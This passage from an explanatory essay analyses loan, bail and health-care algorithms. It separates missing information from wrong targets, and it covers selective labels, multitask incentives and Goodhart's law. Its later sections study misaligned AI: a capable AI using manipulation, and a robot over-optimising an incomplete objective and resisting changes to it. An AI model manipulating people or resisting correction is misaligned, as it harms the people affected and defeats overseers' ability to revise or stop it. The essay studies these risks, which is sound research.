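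The likely reason is that the facts on file overstated women's risk and understated Black borrowers' risk. The platform withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues built their own model from the same inputs, and it made the same errors. Adding race and sex to the model corrected them, but US fair-lending law forbids lenders to do this. The system therefore overcharged women without any human prejudice, and it gave Black borrowers better terms than their repayment record justified.

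Better prediction doesn't necessarily narrow the gaps between groups either. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares a traditional formula with machine learning for predicting default on US mortgages. Their VoxEU column reports that machine learning rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional formula had, but only about half of Black and Hispanic borrowers. A more flexible method may find real patterns that the old formula missed, or it may infer a borrower's race from other facts and use that. According to a summary by the research group FinRegLab, Fuster and colleagues expect that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average prices could also rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

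The file may also contain less about some people. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) argues that lenders are more uncertain about the default risk of groups that banks have traditionally underserved, and that this uncertainty is an important source of inequality in mortgage lending. σ² is large for these groups, so they have the most to gain from an officer who makes the effort to learn more. If Muckley and colleagues are right, officers are also least likely to make that effort for them.

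### Delegating to a partly misaligned AI

The rule b² + v < σ² applies to one kind of decision at a time, and the biased agent in it could equally be a machine. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask more generally when a person should delegate to an AI system whose goals may differ from her own. They consider how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its goals match hers, and its reach, meaning which decisions it can make. She is uncertain about all three and has to choose before she knows which decisions will come up.

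Being willing to delegate every possible decision turns out to require a great deal. If the agent shares the principal's goals, she must "totally trust" its beliefs. Writing E for her expectations and A(X) for what the agent expects some quantity X to be, this means

E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t

For example, if the bank learned only that the system expected to earn at least $5,000 on the baker's loan, the bank would have to expect at least $5,000 too. The condition is stricter if their goals may differ. If the principal learned what the agent believes and wants, it would have to prefer whichever option she prefers. They cannot disagree about even one pair of options, because some possible decision is a choice between exactly those two.

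Hardly anyone needs to delegate every decision, though, and an agent can be visibly wrong and still worth using for a narrower range of decisions. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain when it is certain to rain and 40% when it is certain not to. A principal who has no idea either way should let this forecaster decide whether to take a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, whatever the bet's price. At 90 cents, the forecaster will turn down bets that were sure to win, but the principal would have turned them down as well.

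Better information doesn't always make up for different goals. In another of their examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. She earns 2 on average by always opening it. Bob can first rule out one of the two wrong values, but he values each outcome at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, so he sometimes opens the box when he should leave it shut and sometimes leaves it shut when he should open it. Over the twelve equally likely cases, Alice would earn about 1.92 on average by letting him choose, so she should decide for herself, though the difference is small. Their own tally puts Bob further behind because it omits two of his gains, but the conclusion is the same.

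An agent's access to more options can make delegation worthwhile even if the agent is no wiser than the principal. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and goals, but Alice has access to three boxes and Bob to those three and two better ones. Alice earns 0.67 on average from a random one of her boxes, while Bob earns 1.9 from his five. Even if Bob had a conflict of interest and kept 1 for himself each time, Alice would gain by delegating to him, because she would still receive 0.9 on average.

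This matters for lending because a scoring system can take on applicants whom no officer would have had time to see, as well as decide the officer's cases differently. Automated lenders reached more Black-owned firms in the pandemic partly because they could afford to make small loans and didn't need a branch nearby. The accuracy of an officer's judgment doesn't matter to a firm that would otherwise get no loan. But greater reach can also bring worse problems. A lender that accepts applications from anywhere will hear from more fraudsters than one whose staff know the neighborhood, and Herrmann and colleagues note that a capable AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation.

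From their account, the principal knows what to compare, but she still has to estimate how far the agent's goals depart from hers. They suggest she could learn by alternating between deciding herself and delegating, and seeing which works out better. A bank can do that with small loans, but, as they acknowledge, trial and error is much less useful when a single mistake could be very damaging.

### The assumption about the system's objective

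The model at the start of this section favors the system by assuming that only the officer is biased. It treats h as the best estimate of the loan that the bank really wants to make, but a system trained to avoid late payments estimates something else. If that puts its loans off by k, its average loss is σ² + k². For the established wholesaler, a k of 12 would raise the system's loss from 64 to 208, above the biased officer's 200. Better records on the wholesaler would reduce the 64 but not the 144 that k adds.

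## Missing information and missing goals

The same distinction between missing information and a wrong target applies to any decision a system makes from a record, including a simple yes or no.

Let U be the value of a decision by the intended objective and M its value by the measured one. Let h be the recorded facts about the borrower and s the soft ones. The split uses three quantities:

- V(h, s) is the highest expected U that anyone could achieve with both h and s.
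- V(h) is the highest expected U that anyone could achieve with h alone.
- W(h) is the expected U that results when a system with h alone maximizes M.

The two losses are then

information loss = V(h, s) − V(h)

goal loss = V(h) − W(h)

The two losses add up to the total loss, V(h, s) − W(h), since V(h) cancels. Neither can be negative, because someone who has the soft information can ignore it, and a person who wanted U could do whatever the system does with h. In the model of loan sizes, the information loss is σ² and the goal loss is k².

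The total loss is measured against an ideal decider who has all of the officer's information and wants only what the bank wants. A real officer falls short of that ideal by b² + v, so a large total loss doesn't mean the bank should return the decision to him.

### When better data make decisions worse

Suppose two people apply for loans. The bank would make a profit (M) of $2,000 on applicant A's loan and gain no value that it doesn't measure. It would lose $1,000 on applicant B's loan, because she will fall behind for a while, but gain $3,000 in value that it doesn't measure, because she will bank there for years. The total value (U) is $2,000 for each applicant.

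If their files look the same, the system predicts an average M of 0.5 for each and approves both. Total M is then 1 and total U is 4, the highest U the bank could get. If the bank then buys a data field that lets the system tell them apart, the system rejects B, which raises M to 2 but lowers U to 2.

More data can also help. Add an applicant C, who is worth −3 on M and nothing otherwise:

| What the file reveals | System approves | M | U | Information loss | Goal loss |
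|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates the three | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Which one is C | A and B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Which one is which | A | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the system can't tell the three apart, it rejects them all, because together they would lose 2 on M. Adding a field that distinguishes C from the other two removes both losses. Adding another that separates A from B brings back a goal loss, because the system can then act on a difference that doesn't matter to the bank. M rises both times, so a bank that tracks only M can't tell which kind of field it has added.

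The information loss is therefore what a decider who wanted U would gain from more information, not what the bank would gain by giving that information to its present system. The field that separates A from B is worth nothing to such a decider and −2 to the bank with its present system.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise treats objectives and information as separate sources of misalignment between people and AI systems. He argues that reducing one needn't reduce the other, and that each can make the other worse. By information he mainly means what people can find out about the system, but his point also applies to what the system has on record about borrowers.

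### What bail judges know and what they want

Measuring either loss requires knowing how the rejected cases would have turned out and what the decision-maker was trying to achieve. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) faced both difficulties in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of American bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to jail the defendant until trial, based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In their simulations, decisions based on an algorithm's predictions reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

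Outcome data are incomplete because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after the 2017 paper *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the recorded outcome that an algorithm learns to predict, and here the judges' decisions determine which cases have one.

Lenders have the same problem. Suppose 100 applicants have equally weak files. Officers visit them all and approve the 20 who impress them, of whom 18 repay. Half of the other 80 would also have repaid, but nobody finds out. A system trained on the approved loans learns that 90% of borrowers with such files repay, which is above the 83% the baker's bank needed to justify a loan. If it approves the next 100 such applicants, only 58 will repay. The weak files looked safe because the officers had used soft information to choose who got loans. This error adds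 to the information loss and the goal loss, because W(h) assumes that the system has learned correctly what the recorded facts imply.

Kleinberg and colleagues relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one, with similar cases, releases 80. Researchers have records of how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release, so they can have the algorithm choose ten of them to jail. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80 to see whether the algorithm chose better, without having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

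This works only for jailing more people than the lenient judge does. Jailing 41.9% fewer would mean releasing many people whom the judges had jailed, and a researcher has to estimate how those people would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see more than the record, the data generally only narrow down how well an algorithm would do. To get an exact answer, the paper assumes that among people with the same file, release is unrelated to how they would behave, which amounts to assuming that the judges had no useful soft information.

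A judge may have goals beyond the outcome the algorithm predicts. Economists call these omitted payoffs. If a judge cares most about violent crime or racial inequity, some of her apparent mistakes may serve those goals well. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Their findings address the concern well for goals that can be counted, but not for a goal such as releasing a risky defendant so that he can keep his job.

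Rambachan and Ludwig's *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (2024) goes further with the same data, testing whether any goals, combined with any extra information, could explain a judge's decisions. Suppose a judge may be more lenient toward some ages or races, but within each group cares only about the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. She should then release people below some level of risk and jail those above it. No cutoff fits her decisions if 40% of the people she releases from the riskiest tenth of a group fail to appear, while at most 25% of those she jails from the safest tenth would have. The 25% limit comes from more lenient judges, who release many similar defendants.

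At least 20% of the 25 busiest judges failed this test, underreacting to differences in risk that were visible in the file. The finding held under several assumptions about which recorded traits mattered to the judges. But a judge's goal can still look like an error in this test if it depends on something unrecorded. If defendants with children miss court more often, and a judge is reluctant to jail parents, her decisions could look like bad predictions.

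The study therefore shows that some judges probably predict badly, but it doesn't show that the rest are good at it. The other judges' decisions may reflect knowledge, other goals or mistakes too small for the test to detect. The same uncertainty applies whenever a loan officer disagrees with a model that predicts defaults, and looking only at defaults can't resolve it.

### A health program that aimed at cost

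The effect of a missing goal is easiest to see when researchers keep the data fixed and change only what the system is trained to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programs that give people with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically identified for the program, and doctors were prompted to consider it for patients in the top 45%.

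The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients in the study. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

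Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, less trust in doctors and discrimination may all contribute. Because of this gap, even a more accurate prediction of cost would have understated how ill Black patients were.

They then trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table describes the 3% of patients that each one ranked highest.

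| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

If the hospital wanted the program to reach as much chronic illness as possible, targeting cost instead lost 4.3 of the 14.8 percentage points it could have achieved, or 29%. This is close to a direct measurement of the goal loss, because h is the same in every row.

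Obermeyer and colleagues also give a larger figure, from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have that year, information no algorithm could have had in advance, so the table is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

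The doctors who considered patients for the program corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrollment, so the doctors may not be responsible for the whole gap. Still, they had met many of these patients and presumably cared more about illness than about cost. The result gives less reason to hope that a person reviewing a system's output will restore a goal that its target left out.

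Changing the target had a much larger effect. The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect target too. A patient who can't get to a doctor may have undiagnosed diabetes, so the count probably understates illness among people with poor access to care. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the program, which may not be true of everyone.

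### When to leave data out

Later work on the same health data found a real case like that of applicants A and B. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) asked when a system that predicts the wrong outcome does better with fewer inputs. Suppose that, among people who are alike on everything else in the file, an additional fact is positively correlated with the proxy (the outcome the system predicts) and negatively correlated with the true outcome. Leaving that fact out then improves predictions of the true outcome. The same holds if the signs are reversed, or if the fact is unrelated to the true outcome. Their proof covers models whose prediction changes in proportion to the added fact.

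Their main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a much more heavily policed neighborhood. That person has probably committed fewer offenses, because each offense there is more likely to lead to an arrest. For the same reason, he is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighborhood has little effect on behavior, adding it to the model improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of crime.

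For applicants A and B, the new field is unrelated to the true outcome, since each has a U of 2. Suppose the bank uses its forecast of M as a forecast of U. Without the field, it forecasts 0.5 for each, and the average squared error is 2.25. With the field, it forecasts 2 for A and −1 for B, and the average squared error doubles to 4.5.

For the health program, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data that preserved its main patterns. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. The model with fewer inputs found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, whatever the size of the program. It also selected more Black patients.

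Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that more inputs still generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise. The danger comes from a systematic difference, and someone has to understand how the record came about to know whether there is one.

A small sample may be enough to choose a better target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method for this on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. The method identified cost as the biased target and helped pick a fairer one. But the options were all outcomes the hospital had already recorded, and a bank's missing goals may not be recorded.

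### Which of the officer's goals the bank shares

A model trained to predict default leaves out several things a loan officer may care about, and the bank wants only some of them.

Patience with a borrower in trouble is one example. Suppose the baker owes $50,000 and has missed three months of payments. The bank could sell her ovens now and recover $30,000. If it waits, she may recover and pay in full, or she may fail, leaving ovens worth only $20,000. With a probability p that she recovers, waiting is worth

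20,000 + 30,000p

This is more than $30,000 if p is above one third. But a target of "90 days late within two years" treats the baker who recovers and the baker who fails as the same bad outcome. A system trained on that target can't favor borrowers who are worth waiting for.

The bank presumably wants its officer to wait whenever p is above one third. An officer whose bonus shrinks with every recorded default may want to wait even when p is close to zero. The two kinds of patience look alike from outside, so the bank shouldn't assume that an officer's leniency serves a goal missing from its model.

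Future business is more clearly one of the bank's goals, at least when it is profitable. The trade creditors whom Costello and colleagues studied may have taken more risk for the sake of future business. There is also evidence that judging people by short-term results has cost a lender money. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* examines a high-cost British lender that assigned applicants to loan examiners roughly at random. If the examiners were unbiased, the applicants they only just approved would have been equally profitable in every group.

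The examiners showed no sign of bias on the short-run measure the lender used to evaluate them. But they were biased against immigrants and older applicants when judged by long-run profit, which was the lender's actual goal, and the lender would have earned more by approving more of these applicants. The examiners seem to have pursued the objective they were evaluated on, much as a machine would have.

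Other goals are the officer's alone, such as helping a friend or earning a bonus for loan volume. Replacing him with a default model removes these goals too, and the bank is better off without them.

The borrower's own welfare is harder to classify. Suppose the baker offers her house as security. The officer expects the bank to get its money back whatever happens, but he thinks she will probably lose the house, so he turns her down. The baker's bank did not want to help ruin a family business, so his refusal serves its intended objective. If another bank did want the loan, an officer who refused it would be substituting his values for his employer's, though many people would think better of him for it. LaCroix treats the question of whose interests count as a further source of misalignment, separate from objectives and information. A goal loss of zero means only that the bank got what it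 wanted, and the baker may still be harmed.

A loan officer can usually say what he was trying to do, even when he can't explain the knowledge he relied on. He may be unable to explain why he expects the baker to stay for twenty years, but he can say that this expectation is why he approved the loan. So a bank that asks officers for their reasons, as the company in Zhejiang did, should be able to sort their goals more easily than it can check their evidence.

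### Adding the missing goals to the target

If a default model leaves out future business, the bank can add it to the model's target. The health program is good evidence for this approach, since changing the target removed most of the measured disparity without a new kind of algorithm.

The weight on the added goal needn't be exactly right either. Suppose the system maximizes M + wN, where N is the value the bank used to leave out and w is its weight. Applicant B has an M of −1 and an N of 3, so the system approves her if −1 + 3w is above zero, which means w is above one third. Even a bank that undervalued her loyalty by half would make the right decision. The difficulty of measuring N precisely is therefore a poor reason to leave it out, since leaving it out amounts to setting w to zero.

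Getting any record of N is harder. The bank must wait twenty years to learn whether the baker stays that long. It can learn from older customers, but they chose their bank when switching was harder. Selective labels make this worse, because a bank that has always rejected people like B has no record of how long they stay or what they bring in. Likewise, it can learn what patience is worth only from borrowers someone was patient with. To fill these gaps, the bank would have to approve some applicants its system rejects and then wait for the results.

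The bank will be tempted to use something easier to count than N, such as the number of years a customer stays. Suppose applicant D also has an M of −1 and will stay for twenty years, but only because no other bank will accept her. She will bring in no further profit, so her N is 0, but she scores the same as B on the easier measure. The system approves them both, and the bank loses 1 on D. The bank still gains overall because B is worth 2, but this depends on having enough applicants like B for each one like D, and that ratio can change as the system gets better at finding customers who score well on the new measure.

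Some goals also have no obvious price. A loan officer can refuse to ruin a family business without deciding how much profit that is worth. A bank that includes the same concern in a target has to choose a number, which is uncomfortable, and its managers may disagree about it. But people can see that number and argue about it, while the officer's private trade-off might vary with his mood or how much he likes the borrower.

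LaCroix holds that nobody can specify a system's objective completely and correctly. Most banks probably can't, but the proposal only requires a new target that leads to better decisions than the old one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a subset of cases when collecting it for everyone would cost too much. A bank could check its target this way by reviewing a few hundred old loans in detail, including what the customers did afterwards, to see where the target ranked them wrongly.

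If the bank can't find a usable measure, it can keep the decision away from the system. It could use a default model to decide who gets a loan and let an officer decide what to do when a borrower falls behind. By then, the officer can visit a particular bakery and question its owner, and the bank can judge the officer by how much money it eventually recovers.

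## When maximizing a measured objective lowers the intended one

A system with a large goal loss can still be worth having. Cost was the wrong target for the hospital's program, but the patients with the highest predicted costs had more than three times the average number of chronic conditions. A more worrying claim is that systems drift, meaning that the gap between the measured and intended objectives grows systematically as a system gets better at maximizing the measured one.

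Drift between the measured objective and the intended one can be harmless. Suppose a better system raises a bank's measured profit by $5 million and the value the bank wants by $2 million. The gap has grown by $3 million, but the bank is better off. It has a problem only if that value falls, because it would then have done better with a weaker system. Economists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail the conditions under which this happens.

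### Paying for one task out of two

Economic theory implied that employers should tie pay to results, yet many jobs pay a fixed wage even where good measures of output exist. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs involve several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In the American debate at the time over paying teachers according to their students' test scores, opponents feared that teachers would drill what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills.

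In the simplest version of the model, a worker finds all tasks equally tiring, so he doesn't mind how he divides his effort. If one task earns a bonus and another earns nothing, he puts all his effort into the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a homeowner hiring a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without careful work, even a small bonus for punctuality is a mistake, and the best contract is a fixed fee.

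Most tasks compete less completely than this. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ the same for the unmeasured task, and k the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the employer can measure the first task perfectly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = B₁ − kB₂

Suppose an extra hour on loan files is worth $50 to the bank and an extra hour with existing customers is worth $80. If each hour on files takes half an hour from customers, the best bonus for file work is $50 − $40 = $10 an hour. If it takes 45 minutes, the best bonus is −$10, so the bank should discourage file work even though it is useful. But if an hour on files leads an officer to spend 15 minutes more with customers, perhaps because he finds things to ask them about, the best bonus is $70 an hour.

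Employers can also respond by changing the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. This supports letting a model that predicts default approve loans while an officer handles borrowers in trouble. Another solution is to let the agent own whatever is hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants' long-run value, kept at least 90% of sales, while the managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Hiring matters too, because according to *Misaligned Agents* (2026), an employer can offer stronger incentives on the measured side of a job to a manager who already cares about the poorly measured side.

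Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the multitask result to AI systems. A designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two: fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room. The designer of a self-driving car can easily reward speed but will find it hard to reward cooperation with other drivers, so she may have to reward speed less than she could.

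This advice probably works less well for machines than for people. A fixed wage succeeds in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a mover whose contract covers only boxes. He walks around a vase in his way because he knows what other people would think of him if he broke it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no incentive to avoid the vase, and weakening its reward would make it move fewer boxes without adding that incentive.

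### How good a measure can be

The economist George Baker proposed a way to express how badly a measure distorts effort, in papers from 2000 and 2002. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a short version with two tasks. Let a₁ and a₂ be the effort a worker puts into each. Then

value to the employer = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ = f·a

measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ = g·a

cost of effort to the worker = ½(a₁² + a₂²)

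If the employer pays b for each unit of measured performance, the worker does best by choosing a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. A bigger bonus makes him work harder, but only g affects how he divides his effort. The value of his work minus its cost is

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

This is largest when b = f·g / |g|², which gives

(f·g)² / 2|g|² = ½|f|² cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f and g. An employer who could pay for value directly would get ½|f|². The best attainable share of that is therefore cos²θ, the form in which Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, presents Baker's measure.

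A rough measure that includes every task can be far better than a precise one that omits one. Suppose both of an officer's tasks matter equally to the bank, so f = (1, 1). A measure that counts only the first, g = (1, 0), is at 45 degrees to f, and the bank can get at most half of the ideal value. If the measure counts both but gives the first twice the weight, g = (2, 1), the bank can get 90%.

Baker also used the model to show that a measure should be judged by the actions it rewards. A common mistake is to judge it by how closely it tracks value in past data. In Gibbons's example, a division's earnings and the firm's stock price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings would still lead them to neglect the long run.

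Budde points out that the angle can mislead when tasks affect each other. In his example, only the first task has value but the measure counts both equally, so cos²θ is one half. But if each task makes the other easier, the worker should do some of the second task anyway, and the bank can get three quarters of the ideal value.

The model contains only a limited kind of drift. With f = (1, 1) and g = (1, 0), value minus cost is 0.5 at a bonus of 1, zero at 2 and −1.5 at 3. The value of the work itself keeps rising, though. The loss comes entirely from exhausting the worker, whom the employer has to compensate, and software doesn't get tired. Gibbons also notes that this cost function leaves out competition between tasks for the worker's attention. Without that competition, more effort can't lower the value of the work unless f·g is negative, in which case value falls from the start. Value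 can rise and then fall only if the two goals compete for something, such as attention.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study that competition. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot's objective includes only some of them. They assume that:

- the person always prefers more of each attribute;
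- a shared constraint limits the attributes, so beyond some point more of one means less of another;
- the robot pushes its objective as high as the constraint allows, and nobody changes the objective;
- each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.

If the robot's changes eventually settle, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still higher, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something in its objective, so its changes would not yet have settled. This happens even if the robot isn't hostile and doesn't misunderstand anything.

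A floor may be tolerable, so this alone doesn't prove that the person is worse off. The main theorem adds the condition that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any outcome, however bad, the robot will eventually produce a worse one if some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, the result doesn't hold for at least one incomplete objective.

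Diminishing returns are the most natural way to meet the condition. Suppose the bank has $10 million to lend. It puts m million into loans that repay quickly and u million into loans to customers like applicant B, who will fall behind for a while but stay for years. The bank makes the best loans in each group first, so the value to the bank is √m + √u, with m + u = 10. The system's objective includes only m.

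| m | u | Intended value, √m + √u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the bank starts at m = 2, the system's first changes help, because quick loans are scarce and another million of them is worth more than the million it replaces. At m = 5 the two are worth the same, and beyond that each change loses the bank more than it gains. The system's own measure, however, rises by the same amount with every step from 2 to 10. A bank that tested the system early would see both objectives rise and might conclude that the measure was safe.

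Small changes to the example show which assumptions matter. If value were 2m + u, with no diminishing returns, it would rise steadily from 12 at m = 2 to 20 at m = 10, and leaving u out of the objective would do no harm. With square roots, the worst outcome is 3.16, so a bank that began at m = 0 ends no worse off than it started. But if value were ln m + ln u, it would fall without limit as u approached zero. The claim that an incomplete objective leads to disaster therefore depends on both a shared budget and an omitted goal that can go disastrously wrong.

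Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts on a social network. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and users' limited attention constrains all four. In the simulations, the system eventually left the designers worse off than the simple ranking they began with, whichever two attributes they put in the objective.

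### When the two objectives rise together

The reversal depends on raising m in a way that lowers u, which is often unnecessary. For example, if the bank has been wasting money, better organization may raise both.

Some activities also produce measured and unmeasured goods together. If a visit to the bakery both improves the forecast of default and makes the owner more loyal, a bank that rewards good forecasts will get more visits and more loyalty. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula covers this case with a negative k. But the link has to hold as the bank rewards forecasts more strongly. Once officers can improve their forecasts more cheaply by buying data, stronger rewards no longer produce more visits.

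A system may also enlarge the budget. If automation lets the bank lend $20 million instead of $10 million and the system puts all of it into quick loans, the value is √20, or 4.47, the same as the best division of the old budget. The goal loss is large, because an even split of the new budget would be worth 6.32. But a bank that used to be at m = 2 is still better off. People can therefore disagree about the same results if some compare the system with the past and others compare it with the ideal.

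Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two ways to prevent the reversal. One is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on its objective is a real gain. But someone has to specify which attributes to leave alone, and the omitted ones are often those nobody thought of.

The other is to limit the optimization and keep revising the objective. The bank could target quick loans at m = 2, stop at 5, and switch to the other kind if it finds itself at 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small enough changes improve the outcome if they target whatever the person currently values most relative to the resources it uses. This assumes that the robot doesn't destroy resources, changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. If the robot might destroy resources, the only way to guarantee no loss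 is to switch it off at once.

Combining the two methods gives the best possible outcome in their model. In practice, both methods require some knowledge of u. The bank can stop near m = 5 without measuring loyalty precisely, but it has to notice that loyalty has become scarce.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, in a remark about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern later rephrased this in terms of measures and targets.

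David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize. In the adversarial one, people game the measure. The other three can occur even if nobody is trying to cheat.

The statistical form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional, arises whenever a measure is an imperfect guide. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidate probably isn't the best player, but choosing tall people still works better than choosing at random. The remedy is to expect less of high scorers than their scores indicate. If half of the variation in a credit score is noise, a borrower who scores 10 points above average is probably about 5 points better than average.

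In the extreme-value form, a relationship holds in the ordinary range but not outside it. Among typical firms, less debt may mean less risk. But a bank that sought the firms with the least debt might find mainly those that no one else would lend to. This failure is harder to anticipate because the data on typical firms contain no sign of it.

The causal form arises when someone changes a measure that correlates with the intended outcome but doesn't cause it. Suppose borrowers with savings accounts default less because organized people tend to open them. If the bank makes every borrower open one, defaults won't fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same problem with written answers. If informative answers tend to be long, selecting for length may produce longer answers that are no better.

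All three forms widen the gap between the measured and the intended objective, but only some cases make the intended one fall.

### When extreme scores are mostly errors

Several papers model the measure M as the intended goal G plus an error ξ, so that M = G + ξ, and examine how the average of G changes as one selects ever higher values of M. Whether that average falls depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

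Suppose 100,000 people apply for loans, and their true value to the bank follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One scoring system adds random noise from the same bell curve to each applicant's true value. Another scores everyone correctly except for 100 random applicants, whose scores are 100 too high because of a misplaced decimal point. The table shows the average true value of the applicants each system ranks highest.

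| Share approved | Ordinary noise | Rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.2% | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.4 | 0 |

The system with rare errors does better until the bank becomes very selective, and then all of its advantage disappears. With ordinary noise, greater selectivity always helps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a general version of this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When the errors follow a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. But when they follow a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, and have a thicker tail than the goal, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak case, in which optimization can be useless, from a strong one, in which it can be actively harmful.

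Even in the last row of the table, the bank does no worse than if it approved people at random, because the errors are unrelated to the applicants' true value. Selection can do worse than chance only if large errors are more common among applicants with low true value. If misplaced decimal points occurred only in the files of disorganized borrowers whose true value averaged −1, the top 0.1% would average −1 too.

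Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow for such links between the goal and the error. When both follow bell curves, the average goal among cases with a measure above a high threshold m is approximately

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. If a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, the average goal is 0.8m, so it rises without limit as selection gets stricter. This is a counterexample to the idea that optimizing an imperfect measure must eventually backfire.

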